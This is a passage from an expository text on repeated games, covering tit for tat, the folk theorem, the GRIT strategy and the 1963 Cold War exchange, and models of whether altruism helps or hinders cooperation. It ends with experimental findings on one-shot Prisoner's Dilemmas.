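which is 2/3 here. An altruist needs the same weight, 2/3, to cooperate with a cooperator. The thresholds match because tit for tat makes the defector suffer, one round later, exactly the loss he caused. An altruist multiplies the other player's loss by $a$, and a selfish player multiplies his own future loss by δ.

Tit for tat's threat is less credible than grim trigger's. If δ is above 2/3, a player whose partner has defected once would do better to overlook it, because retaliating starts a cycle in which the two players take turns defecting.

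Players who are too impatient for steady cooperation can still gain by deliberately taking turns cooperating. On his turn, a player gets 0 instead of the 1 point he would get from mutual defection, but in the next round he gets 5 instead of 1. If a missed turn by either player ends the arrangement, they can sustain it when δ is at least 1/4, which is also the minimum altruism weight needed to cooperate with a defector. At δ = 0.4, the player who cooperates first averages 1.43 points after discounting and the other averages 3.57, so both get more than the 1 point from mutual defection.

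### The folk theorem

Many other patterns of play can also be equilibria. James Friedman showed that sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than a one-shot Nash equilibrium does, by threatening to return to that equilibrium. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) extends this result to harsher threats. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can hold him to when he responds as well as he can. Any feasible payoffs above every player's minimax can be the average payoffs in an equilibrium if the players are patient enough, a result known as the folk theorem.

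The harsher threats are more difficult to make credible, because punishing may also hurt the punisher. In Fudenberg and Maskin's model, players therefore punish for a limited time, and they also punish anyone who fails to do his part. With three or more players, the result also requires a condition that makes it possible to reward those who punish.

The theorem is general enough to allow bad equilibria as well as good ones. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, always defecting remains an equilibrium at every discount factor. If the players are patient, there is also an equilibrium in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only every second round. The first averages 1.5 points and the second 4, so both gain compared with mutual defection, but very unequally.

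In other games, repetition can even make everyone worse off. In the earlier duopoly, two selfish firms make 4 units each and earn 16. Suppose instead that each makes 5.5 units and earns 5.5, and that any deviation leads to a round in which both make 12 units and the price falls to zero. Neither firm can earn anything in that round, whatever it does, and a firm that refuses to take part triggers another such round. A firm that cut its output from 5.5 to 3.25 would earn 10.56, gaining 5.06 now but losing 5.5 in the next round, so neither firm will do it if δ is at least 0.92. The firms can therefore keep earning only about a third of their one-shot profit.

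### Small steps between two firms

Small concessions require much less patience than large ones in the duopoly. Suppose both firms cut their output from 4 to $4-e$, and go back to 4 forever if either cheats. While they cooperate, each earns $16+4e-2e^2$. A firm that cheats does best by making $4+e/2$ units, which earns it $(4+e/2)^2$. It gains $2.25e^2$ once and loses $4e-2e^2$ in every later round, so the cut is sustainable if

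$$\delta \ge \frac{2.25e^2}{2.25e^2+4e-2e^2}=\frac{9e}{16+e}.$$

| Cut by each firm | Profit of each | One-time gain from cheating | Loss in each later round | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16.38 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| 0.25 | 16.88 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 17.50 | 0.56 | 1.50 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 18.00 | 2.25 | 2.00 | 0.53 |

Halving a small cut roughly halves the value of future cooperation but quarters the gain from cheating, so firms with any positive discount factor can sustain some cut. Two altruistic firms with a weight of 0.2 would make a cut of 0.25 in a single round. Selfish firms can sustain the same cut in repeated play if their discount factor is at least 0.14.

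The Prisoner's Dilemma with two actions has no such small step. Players could try to concede less by using a random signal that both can see to pick the rounds in which they cooperate, say 10% of them. But defecting in one of those rounds still gains a player 2 points, while the future cooperation that player stands to lose is worth only a tenth as much as full cooperation. Cooperating less often therefore takes more patience. If players cooperate in a share $p$ of rounds, they need a discount factor of at least $1/(1+p)$, which is 0.5 for full cooperation and 0.91 for cooperation in 10% of rounds.

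### Gradual exchange during the Cold War

In 1962, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that one side in the Cold War start "an arms race in reverse". He called the plan GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction. The magazine Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes his rules. One side publicly announces a concession, invites the other to reciprocate in some form, and then makes the concession. It takes bigger risks only as the other side responds. It also varies its concessions, from science and culture to disarmament, and keeps making them for a considerable time even without an immediate response.

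This persistence makes GRIT more forgiving than tit for tat, and starting with small concessions limits the losses when the other player cheats. In the duopoly, a firm that cuts its output by 0.1 earns about 0.2 less than at the one-shot equilibrium if its rival cheats, and 0.38 more if its rival makes the same cut. One matched round therefore more than makes up for being cheated once. With a cut of 1, the firm loses 2.5 when cheated and gains only 2 from a matched round, so one matched round isn't enough.

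A brief exchange in 1963 resembled Osgood's plan. President Kennedy announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Five days later, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers, and within ten days of Kennedy's speech negotiators had agreed on a hotline between the two governments. By autumn the exchange was stalling, which the sociologist Amitai Etzioni attributed to the approaching election year, American worries about raised expectations, and objections from allies, especially West Germany. The Soviets had also begun to offer initiatives, which Washington had to answer or risk souring relations.

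The episode is weak evidence for Osgood's strategy. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said Kennedy had no initiatives in mind beyond the speech. The Cuban Missile Crisis had also just given both governments a strong reason to reduce tension. Clinton St. Quarterly adds that many of the gestures mattered more psychologically than strategically, and that neither side gave up anything that would limit its options later.

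Gestures this small may reveal little about whoever makes them. In the duopoly, a firm that keeps to a cut of 0.1 shows only that it is patient enough for that cut, and it might still cheat on a larger one. *Overcoming Mistrust* (Kydd, 2000) presents a model in which small cooperative gestures do build trust, including between players who aren't altruistic but meet repeatedly. But *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), which applies a similar idea to Mikhail Gorbachev's policies at the end of the Cold War, finds that reassurance is possible only if trustworthy players are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. A concession reassures the other side only if it is risky enough that an untrustworthy player would be less likely to make it.

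Reciprocity can make it harder to judge another player's intentions. *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* (2024) considers a state that doesn't know whether another is hostile. If the first state rewards every concession and punishes every hostile act, even a hostile state has good reason to cooperate, so cooperation is weak evidence of its intentions. If the first state reciprocates less, cooperation is a better sign of good intentions, but hostile states cooperate less in the meantime.

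### Raising the stakes and giving slightly less

In 1998, the biologists Gilbert Roberts and Thomas Sherratt proposed a similar strategy, called raise-the-stakes, for animals that help each other. An animal offers a little help at the first meeting, then more if its partner matches it. Roberts and Sherratt found that this strategy can spread in a population of non-altruists and that others can't exploit it effectively.

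They were responding to the worry that when help can vary in amount, partners may cheat by always giving slightly less than they receive. The duopoly shows how far this can go. Suppose each firm matches the cut its rival made in the previous round. If both are cutting by $e$ and one firm reduces its cut by a tiny amount $\eta$, it gains about $3e\eta$ at once. Its rival then matches the smaller cut, and each firm earns about $(4-4e)\eta$ less in every later round. The firm gains overall if $e$ is above

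$$\frac{4\delta}{3+\delta}.$$

At a discount factor of 0.9, the firms' cuts would therefore shrink from 1 to about 0.92, leaving profits of 17.99 instead of 18. At 0.5, the cuts would shrink to 0.57 and profits would be 17.63. Two altruists would make the same cuts in a single round if each gave the other's profit a weight of 0.9 in the first case or 0.5 in the second. As with tit for tat, a firm facing a matching rival weights its own future loss as an altruist weights the other's loss.

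Cheating by small amounts therefore limits how far matching players can raise their stakes, but it doesn't reduce their concessions to zero in this game. Such strategies may fare worse under evolution. In *Evolutionary dynamics of the continuous iterated prisoner's dilemma*, a generous strategy earns the highest possible payoff against itself, but uncooperative strategies can always invade at the equilibrium point.

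The firms could prevent small-scale cheating by returning to 4 units after any shortfall. But they would then have to observe each other's output exactly, because a single mistake would end their cooperation for good.

### What happens when players make mistakes

Tit for tat also works badly when players make mistakes. Suppose two players using it are cooperating when one defects by accident. In the next round each copies the other's last move, so the second player defects and the first cooperates. They switch roles every round after that, and each gets 5 and 0 in turn, for an average of 2.5 per round instead of 3.

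Another mistake may restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection. Over a long game, the players spend a quarter of their time in each of the four possible combinations of moves, and each averages 2.25 points. In *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, Molander (1985) showed that the average falls this far however rare mistakes are. Rarer mistakes disrupt cooperation less often, but they also restore it less often.

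Molander's remedy is to cooperate unconditionally some of the time. A player using generous tit for tat always cooperates after the other cooperates, and cooperates with probability $g$ after the other defects. Too much generosity invites exploitation. For very patient players, the highest safe value is

$$g=\min\left\{1-\frac{T-R}{R-S},\;\frac{R-P}{T-P}\right\}.$$

The first limit makes an occasional defection unprofitable. A player who defects once gains T − R and loses R − S in the next round with probability $1-g$, so in the standard game $3(1-g)$ must be at least 2. The second limit deters constant defection, whose average of $5g+(1-g)$ points per round must not exceed the 3 points from mutual cooperation. The limits on $g$ are 1/3 and 1/2, and both must hold, so a player can safely forgive up to a third of defections. The limit is lower when players are less patient, falling to 26%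 with a discount factor of 0.9 and to zero with a discount factor of 2/3.

Suppose each player does the opposite of what he intends 1% of the time. If both play strict tit for tat, they average 2.25 points. If both forgive a tenth of defections, the average rises to 2.91, and if they forgive a third, it rises to 2.97.

Grim (1996), in *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma*, reproduced an earlier result by Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund in a simulation of 121 competing strategies. Strategies that almost always defected did well at first, but a strict version of tit for tat had displaced them by the 250th generation. Strict tit for tat was needed to clear out the defectors, but it was then replaced by a version that forgave about 10% of defections, followed by versions that forgave about 20% and finally 30%.

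The simulation let strategies recover from unrealistically small numbers. At one point, the eventual winner made up less than a trillionth of the population. Grim also ran versions in which players occupied squares on a grid, played their neighbours and copied the most successful one. The most successful strategy there appeared to be forgiving two-thirds of defections, twice the safe limit. One likely reason is that forgiving players on a grid tend to have forgiving neighbours, so they need less protection from exploitation.

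Other strategies repair mistakes without forgiving at random. A contrite player who defects by accident accepts the retaliation and keeps cooperating, so cooperation resumes after two rounds. To do this, he has to know that the mistake was his own. In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wu and Axelrod (1995) found that generosity works very well against players who haven't adapted to mistakes, and that contrition restores cooperation even faster among players who have.

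Pavlov is a strategy of changing one's move after a low payoff. If one of two Pavlov players defects by accident, the other gets 0 and switches to defecting. Both then get 1, so both switch back to cooperating. But against someone who always defects, a Pavlov player keeps switching and averages only half a point per round.

### When everyone knows which round is last

All of these strategies depend on a future in which players can reward or punish each other. If both players know which round is last, a selfish player will defect in that round because the other can't retaliate afterward. Since cooperating earlier can't change what happens in the last round, neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first. The same reasoning applies to the firms, however small their cuts.

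In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) showed that a little doubt about whether a player is selfish can stop this unravelling. Suppose player 1 is selfish, but player 2 thinks there is a 10% chance that he always plays tit for tat. If player 1 defects after player 2 has cooperated, he reveals that he is selfish, and both players defect from then on.

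Player 2 can cooperate until player 1 first defects. Compared with constant mutual defection, he loses at most 1 point, and he gains 2 points per round if player 1 plays tit for tat. With 60 rounds left, he can expect to gain at least $0.1\times 2\times 60-1=11$ points.

A selfish player 1 can share in this gain by pretending to be a reciprocator. Tit for tat never leaves him more than 5 points behind player 2. If he instead defects on a cooperator, he gains at most 4 points over mutual defection, and only once. He does better to keep pretending while enough rounds remain.

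Kreps and colleagues prove that if the equilibrium isn't Pareto-dominated by another, nobody defects until a fixed number of rounds remain. In the standard game, that number is at most

$$3+\frac{6}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the probability player 2 gives to tit for tat. With a probability of 10%, the limit is 63 rounds, so in a game of 1,000 rounds both players cooperate for at least the first 937. With a probability of 1%, the limit is 603 rounds, which guarantees nothing in a game of 100. Kreps and colleagues say that their limits are loose, so cooperation may last longer than this.

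Cooperation can arise even when player 2 knows that player 1 is selfish and not a reciprocator, if player 1 isn't sure that player 2 knows this. Player 1 then plays tit for tat in the hope of deceiving player 2, and player 2 acts as if he were deceived because he gains from the cooperation too. Similarly, *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that cooperation becomes possible if the number of rounds is very slightly short of common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when both players know it, both know that both know it, and so on.

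Kreps and colleagues also consider players who think the other might prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator. Some of Fehr and Schmidt's players have this preference. With this kind of doubt, long-lasting cooperation requires both players to be unsure about each other. Even then, it is only one of the possible equilibria, and each player has to expect the other to cooperate.

Fudenberg and Maskin show that with other kinds of doubt, a long game with a known end can have almost any outcome the folk theorem allows, including bad ones. We can therefore predict cooperation from a small suspicion that the other player is irrational only if the suspicion is that he might reciprocate. In *Rational actors, tit-for-tat types, and the evolution of cooperation*, Guttman uses an evolutionary model with both rational players and players who always use tit for tat to explain where that suspicion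 could come from.

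## Does altruism make repeated cooperation easier or harder?

Altruists are less tempted to cheat a partner, but they are also less willing to punish one who cheats.

Bernheim and Stark (1988), in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, challenged the view that altruism always helps families, warning that altruists "may be extremely reluctant to punish betrayals". In their repeated game, two relatives sustain cooperation by threatening to return to their one-shot equilibrium if either cheats. When altruism makes that equilibrium better for both, returning to it is a milder punishment. Alger and Weibull (2017), in *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists*, compare this to a loving parent whose threats a child doesn't believe. Altruism also reduces the gain from cheating, but Bernheim and Stark showed that the weaker punishment can outweigh this effect. Altruists then need a higher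 discount factor than selfish players to sustain the same cooperation.

Threats to withhold help have the same weakness. Alger and Weibull describe an earlier model in which people who care about each other save too little for old age, because each expects the others to help if necessary. They would all be better off if they could commit to refusing. Ellingsen and Johannesson similarly conclude in *Promises, Threats and Fairness* that fair-minded people make more credible promises to behave fairly but less credible threats to punish unfairness.

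### Which threats can altruists use?

Suppose two players with the same altruism weight repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They use grim trigger, so one defection leads to mutual defection forever. Each player's utility is $3(1+a)$ in a round when both cooperate, 5 in the round when he cheats, and $1+a$ in every round after that. Cheating therefore gains him $2-3a$ once and loses him $2(1+a)$ in each later round. He has no reason to cheat if

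$$\delta \ge \frac{2-3a}{4-a}.$$

Alger and Weibull derive this condition for the same game with all payoffs doubled. The required discount factor falls from 0.50 for selfish players to 0.37 at a weight of 0.2 and 0.33 at a weight of 0.25. Up to a weight of 0.25, altruism helps by making cheating less tempting and by making mutual defection more painful, because the cheater also minds what his partner loses.

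Above a weight of 1/4, mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium, so neither player believes a threat to defect forever. Alger and Weibull conclude that no discount factor is high enough to sustain cooperation at weights between 1/4 and 2/3, but they consider only grim trigger. At weights of 2/3 or more, altruists cooperate without any threat.

Another threat can replace it. In a single round, moderate altruists have equilibria in which one cooperates and the other defects. The players can agree that if one of them cheats, he will be the sole cooperator from then on. The threat is credible because each player is already choosing his best response. With this threat, the players need a discount factor of only

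$$\delta \ge \frac{2-3a}{5-5a}.$$

No harsher punishment is possible, because a player whose partner always defects can still choose his own best response.

After a betrayal, two altruists might instead return to the symmetric equilibrium, in which both randomise. That threat is credible too, but it sustains cooperation only if the discount factor is at least $(1+a)/(4-a)$, which rises with altruism.

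| Altruism weight a | Threat of mutual defection | Threat of making the cheater the sole cooperator | Threat of both randomising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | not credible | not available |
| 0.2 | 0.37 | not credible | not available |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | not credible | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | not credible | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| 0.6 | not credible | 0.10 | 0.47 |

The last column shows the effect that worried Bernheim and Stark. At a weight of 0.6, two players who randomise average 2.86 points each, so they lose almost nothing if cooperation breaks down. They therefore need nearly as much patience as a selfish pair to sustain cooperation.

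Altruists can avoid the problem if they are prepared to exploit a cheater (third column). The punished player gets 0 points per round, less than the 1 point a selfish cheater gets under grim trigger, and he accepts this because he cares about his partner. The punishment doesn't have to last forever. At a weight of 0.4, one round is enough if the discount factor is at least 0.36. But the players do need to agree on who cheated first.

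Some Prisoner's Dilemmas avoid this difficulty. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every weight below 1, so grim trigger stays credible. The minimum discount factor it requires falls from 0.50 for selfish players to 0.25 at a weight of 0.2 and to zero at 1/3.

### Two firms for which it hardly matters

In the linear duopoly, altruism weakens the temptation and the punishment by almost the same proportion. Suppose both firms make 3 units, which maximises their joint profit, and return to their own one-shot equilibrium if either cheats. Firms with an altruism weight of $a$ then need a discount factor of at least

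$$\delta \ge \frac{(3+a)^2}{(3+a)^2+8(1+a)}.$$

The gains and losses in the table are in utility, since that is what the firms act on.

| Altruism weight a | One-time gain from cheating | Loss in each later round | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 | 2.00 | 0.529 |
| 0.2 | 1.44 | 1.35 | 0.516 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.505 |

An altruistic firm gains less by cheating, but it loses less afterwards, because two altruistic firms limit their output even without the threat of punishment. At a weight of 0.5, each earns 17.63 when cooperation breaks down, compared with 18 when it holds.

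Impatient firms benefit more from altruism than the table suggests, because they can't sustain the full cut in output. With a discount factor of 0.1, two selfish firms using this kind of threat can earn at most 16.65 each, while two firms with an altruism weight of 0.2 can earn 17.26 each. With a discount factor of 0.4, the gap is much smaller, at 17.87 against 17.94. Altruism and patience are largely substitutes here, so firms with a lot of one gain little from the other.

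### When the first favours are almost free

Nakao (2008), in *Can Altruism Hinder Cooperation?*, models two players who repeatedly choose how much to give each other. A gift of size $x$ raises the recipient's material payoff by $x$ and lowers the giver's by $c(x)$, which rises faster as the gift gets larger. As in Bernheim and Stark's model, if either player cheats, both return to their one-shot equilibrium. Altruism hinders cooperation if it reduces the loss from this punishment by a larger percentage than it reduces the gain from cheating.

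Which of these happens depends on how much small gifts reduce the giver's payoff. In a single round, an altruist gives until his marginal loss equals his altruism weight. If giving $x$ reduces his payoff by $x^2$, a player with a weight of 0.01 gives 1% of the amount that would be best for the pair. If the loss is $x^4$, small gifts reduce his payoff so little that the same player gives 22% of the best amount. Even very weak altruists then give each other a lot without any threat, and punishment can't remove these gifts.

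The table converts Nakao's parameter to the altruism weight and shows the discount factor that players need to sustain the best gifts.

| Altruism weight a | One-shot gift, cost x² | Discount factor needed, cost x² | One-shot gift, cost x⁴ | Discount factor needed, cost x⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.50 | 0% | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 0.50 | 22% | 0.31 |
| 0.2 | 20% | 0.45 | 58% | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.40 | 79% | 0.36 |
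| 0.8 | 80% | 0.36 | 93% | 0.35 |

With the first cost function, altruism always makes cooperation easier. With the second, cooperation gets harder at first as the altruism weight rises, and the requirement for cooperation peaks at a weight of roughly 0.25. For smaller gifts, the requirement eventually drops to zero. For example, anyone with a weight above 0.30 gives two-thirds of the best amount unprompted.

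Altruism can leave both players worse off than selfishness, but in this example the loss is small. At a discount factor of 0.25, selfish players are just patient enough to sustain the best gifts. Altruists with a weight of 0.2 can sustain gifts only 90% as large, but each gets 98% of the best possible payoff, because the last part of a gift lowers the giver's payoff almost as much as it raises the recipient's. If the players were too impatient for any threat to work, the selfish players would get nothing, while the altruists would each get 74% of the best payoff.

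Nakao cites two studies of lending as evidence that this happens in practice. In the late nineteenth century, reformers tried and failed to copy Germany's successful rural credit cooperatives in Ireland. The historian Timothy Guinnane suggested that Irish borrowers were too close to one another to make credible threats against defaulters. In Thailand, Ahlin and Townsend (2007) found that groups of borrowers with stronger social ties repaid their loans less reliably.

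Neither study is strong evidence about altruism. Close neighbours may care about each other, but they may also find it easier to conspire against a lender. A default is a loss to the lender, so a lower repayment rate doesn't show that the borrowers were worse off.

### A game in which punishers need a threat too

The punishments so far have been equilibria of the one-shot game, so players needed no further incentive to carry them out. Harsher punishments require players to do things they would rather not do, and altruists are likely to find this harder. Povey (2020), in *Socially Optimal Altruism in a Game of Sequential Punishment*, uses a parable about an island to study such punishments.

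The islanders sit in adjoining gardens, drinking beer. They finish one at a time, and each must then either walk to his bin or throw his bottle into someone else's garden. A bottle lowers the payoff of the person whose garden it lands in by 1. Throwing it saves the thrower a walk, which raises his payoff by $\pi$. The value of $\pi$ varies randomly between 0 and 1, and everyone can see it. Since $\pi$ is always less than 1, total welfare is highest if nobody throws. Each islander has only one bottle, but he still cares what lands in his garden after he has disposed of it. The islanders can therefore threaten that if anyone throws a bottle, everyone who finishes after him will throw theirs into his garden.

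Povey identifies three effects of altruism:

- The temptation effect: an altruist gains less by throwing his bottle, because he minds the damage.
- The willingness effect: an altruist is less willing to throw a bottle at an offender.
- The severity effect: an altruist suffers less from the punishment, because he is glad that the people punishing him are saved a walk.

Suppose all values of $\pi$ are equally likely and everyone has altruism weight $a$. The temptation is strongest for someone with a walk worth almost 1, who gains $1-a$ by throwing. If everyone then punishes him, each later bottle costs him 1, less $a/2$ for the average walk it saves. The threat deters him if

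$$\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\left(1-\frac{a}{2}\right)\ge 1-a.$$

The punishers must also be willing to act. The most reluctant is someone standing next to his bin, who saves nothing by throwing and values the damage to the offender at $a$. If he refuses, the islanders throw all later bottles at him instead. That costs him $1-a$ per round, since he is hit and the original offender is spared. He therefore punishes only if

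$$\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}(1-a)\ge a, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \delta\ge a.$$

When altruism is above the discount factor, islanders with short walks refuse to punish. The punishment becomes less frequent, which also makes refusing less risky, so still more islanders refuse. These are the weights that can keep the island free of litter:

| Discount factor | Altruism weights that work |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | none below 1 |
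| 0.42 | about 0.42 |
| 0.45 | 0.31 to 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0 to 0.60 |
| 0.60 | 0 to 0.74 |
| 0.90 | 0 to 0.96 |

Povey calls this a "Goldilocks" level of altruism, neither too low nor too high. A weight of 0.42 works for the widest range of discount factors. The lower limit matters only when islanders are fairly impatient, because selfish islanders can keep the island clean if the discount factor is at least 0.5. (Povey's proposition gives 2/3, which is sufficient but higher than his formula requires.) The upper limit exists at every discount factor. Povey proves that for any distribution of $\pi$ with a smooth density, weights close enough to 1 fail even with the most effective punishments.

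This result depends on the assumption that a walk can be worth almost as much as the damage. Some islanders are then tempted to throw a bottle at any weight below 1, so altruism alone never keeps the island clean. If no walk were worth more than 0.8, islanders with a weight of 0.8 or more would never throw one, so it wouldn't matter that they were poor punishers.

Other assumptions also favour the result. Punishing an offender saves the punisher a walk, which makes the punishment less painful for an altruistic offender. A fine that nobody received would avoid this problem, although Povey notes that it would waste money. Everyone moves only once, so an offender can't earn forgiveness through later behaviour. Everyone is also equally altruistic, so the island has no selfish minority that would readily punish offenders.

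Failing to keep the island perfectly clean may also matter little. At a discount factor of 0.5, the loss above the workable range is greatest at an altruism weight of about 0.77. By Povey's formula, islanders with this weight throw only the 13% of bottles that they would have to walk furthest to dispose of properly. The total net loss is less than 2% of what it would be if everyone threw every bottle. Povey describes the loss from excessive altruism as potentially significant, and it can be larger when the walks have a different distribution. In this case, though, the islanders' reluctance to litter makes up for most of their reluctance to punish.

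Povey also quotes a concern that Stark raised in 1989. If a moderate amount of altruism makes a group worse off and a large amount makes it better off, a group whose altruism grows gradually will become worse off before it becomes better off. Nakao's second cost function produces this pattern. Povey's island can produce it too, but for some distributions of $\pi$ and discount factors, more altruism helps at every level.

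### Altruism and anger at free riders

People also punish for reasons that have nothing to do with future cooperation. Hwang and Bowles (2012), in *Is altruism bad for cooperation?*, consider a group that meets only once, whose members punish free riders because they are angry with them. Each of $n$ members contributes an effort $e$ between 0 and 1, which costs him $e^2/2$ and gives every member, including himself, a benefit of $me$. After seeing the contributions, members can pay to punish one another. Each maximises

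$$u_i=x_i-s_i-c_i+\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}(a+r\,b_j)(x_j-s_{ij}).$$

Here $x_i$ is what he gets from the project, $s_i$ is the punishment he receives, $c_i$ is what he spends on punishing others, and $s_{ij}$ is the punishment he inflicts on member $j$. Member $j$'s standing, $b_j=2e_j-1$, runs from −1 if he contributes nothing to 1 if he contributes everything. A member's concern for $j$ is the sum of unconditional altruism, $a$, and reciprocity, $r$. The reciprocity turns into hostility if $j$ contributes less than half. Both are spread over the whole group, so $a$ is the combined weight on all the others.

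A member punishes $j$ only if hostility outweighs altruism, which means that $j$ can avoid punishment by contributing

$$e=\frac12-\frac{a}{2r}.$$

As altruism rises, this safe contribution falls. Over a certain range of $a$, members contribute exactly this much, because fear of punishment makes them contribute up to it and their altruism is too weak to make them contribute more. Within this range, higher altruism therefore lowers contributions.

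For example, suppose ten people have a reciprocity of $r=0.2$ and each unit of effort is worth $m=0.2$ to every member. In all the cases below, everyone contributes enough to avoid punishment, so nobody spends anything on it.

| Altruism a | Contribution of each | Material payoff of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
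| 1 | 0.39 | 0.71 |

When altruism, $a$, rises from 0 to 0.12, every member's payoff falls by more than half, because altruism softens punishment but is still too weak to replace it. Above 0.12, altruism makes people contribute more than self-interest requires, and payoffs rise again, but they don't return to their starting level within the range that Hwang and Bowles consider, which stops at $a=1$. In a group of ten, however, $a=1$ is a weight of only 0.11 on each other person. If the formula still holds beyond that range, members with a weight of 0.17 on each other person would contribute as much as members without altruism did, and those with a weight of 0.42 would contribute everything they could.

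Hwang and Bowles also prove that the harmful range is wider in more reciprocal groups. It runs from $r(1-2m-4r)$ to $r(1-2m)$, a width of $4r^2$, unless members are already contributing everything at the lower end. Stronger reciprocity widens the gap between what members contribute with and without the threat of punishment, so contributions have further to fall. Each increase in altruism also lowers the safe contribution by less. More reciprocal groups can still contribute more. At $a=0.06$, members with $r=0.1$ contribute 0.20 and members with $r=0.2$ contribute 0.35.

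Some evidence suggests that altruists punish less. Hwang and Bowles cite an experiment in which American students who were one standard deviation more altruistic spent, on average, 0.13 standard deviations less on punishment. Among Russian adults, those who contributed more to a shared fund also punished low contributors less, after allowing for how much everyone had contributed. These findings support the model's assumption about punishers, but they don't show that altruism lowered anyone's contributions, and the effect among the students was small.

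The model also leaves out a way altruism could strengthen punishment. Hwang and Bowles acknowledge that people who care about a free rider's victims may be angrier with him, which could cancel the effect. Altruists might also punish him to make him contribute more in future, for the good of the group. If members could reward high contributors instead of punishing low ones, more altruism could not reduce contributions.

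Hwang and Bowles suggest that a group might do best if some of its members were altruists and others were reciprocators, because altruism would then not make the punishers more lenient. They haven't worked out this case in detail, and they describe an evolutionary process that could undo this mix. While free riders are rare, altruists benefit from the cooperation that reciprocators enforce without giving up any of their own payoff to punish, so they gradually replace the reciprocators. Free riders can then return and exploit the altruists until cooperation collapses.

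## What have experiments with people found?

Experimenters can't observe an altruism weight directly, so they infer it from what people do with real money. The inference is clearest when a generous choice can't be rewarded later. In the dictator game, for example, one person decides how much of a sum to give to a stranger, who has no say. An anonymous Prisoner's Dilemma played once also rules out a later reward. In a repeated game, however, a selfish person may make the same choices as an altruist.

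### Cooperation in a single round

Many people cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, but researchers disagree about which payoffs matter. Mengel (2018), in *Risk and Temptation*, combined 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants to compare the temptation to exploit a cooperator with the risk of being exploited by a defector. Risk best explained differences in cooperation between one-shot games, and temptation best explained those between games with a fixed number of rounds. Mengel concluded that policymakers would do better to reduce the risk of cooperating than the temptation to defect.

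Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) reached a different conclusion in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*. They found that only 36 of Mengel's 73 one-shot games were Prisoner's Dilemmas in which mutual cooperation gave the highest total payoff. In those 36, the estimated effect of risk shrank by more than four-fifths and was no longer statistically significant, although halving the sample also made any effect harder to detect.

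They then ran their own experiments, using eight games that varied temptation, risk and the gain from mutual cooperation separately. In one experiment, they recruited 162 students and 160 online workers to play all eight games, with no results shown until the end. Three students and 39 workers dropped out partway. In another experiment, 1,609 online workers played one game each. A larger gain from mutual cooperation raised cooperation in all three samples. Greater temptation lowered it only among people who played all eight games and could compare them. Risk had no clear effect in any sample.

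The table combines the cooperation rates in the larger experiment with the payoffs to give average earnings if pairs form at random, because the rates alone don't show who gained.

| Payoffs T, R, P, S | Share cooperating | Average of cooperators | Average of defectors | Average of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600, 500, 200, 90 | 61% | 340 | 444 | 381 |
| 600, 500, 200, 20 | 64% | 327 | 456 | 374 |
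| 800, 500, 200, 90 | 59% | 332 | 554 | 423 |
| 800, 500, 200, 20 | 53% | 274 | 518 | 389 |
| 600, 500, 400, 180 | 47% | 330 | 494 | 417 |
| 600, 500, 400, 40 | 50% | 270 | 500 | 385 |
| 800, 500, 400, 180 | 56% | 359 | 624 | 476 |
| 800, 500, 400, 40 | 53% | 284 | 612 | 438 |

In the first four games, two selfish players would get 200 each. Cooperators averaged more than 200, and defectors averaged even more. In the last four, two selfish players would get 400 each, and cooperators averaged less than 400. In the sixth game, even the overall average was below 400, because a cooperator and a defector together get only 640, compared with 800 for two defectors.

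The same split appears among the students, who cooperated less. Their cooperators averaged between 202 and 291 in the first four games and between 169 and 302 in the last four. Cooperators average more than P only when the share of people cooperating is above $(P-S)/(R-S)$, which is 27% or 38% in the first four games and 69% or 78% in the last four. People cooperated less when there was less to gain, but the drop was too small to avoid these losses.

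### Is it altruism?

A fixed altruism weight would explain why risk matters so little. An altruist who thinks the other player is equally likely to cooperate or defect needs a weight of 0.26 to cooperate in the first game. He needs 0.32 in the second game, where the risk is higher, 0.41 in the third, where the temptation is higher, and 0.62 in the fifth, where the gain from cooperation is smaller. Risk has a small effect because lowering S makes cooperating with a defector worse for him but also makes defecting on a cooperator more harmful to the cooperator.

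Altruism explains the levels of cooperation less well. By the same calculation, cooperating in the last game requires a weight of 0.77, yet 53% of the online workers cooperated. It seems unlikely that half of them cared about an anonymous stranger three-quarters as much as about themselves. Some may have paid little attention to the payoffs. Gächter and colleagues found that these workers' expectations about the other player depended mostly on which option was labeled "A".

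Other motives could produce this cooperation. Gächter and colleagues mention satisfaction from the act of cooperating, a belief that it is right, thinking as a team, and a half-belief that one's own choice influences the other person's. They call their explanations speculative because they didn't design the experiments to separate these motives.

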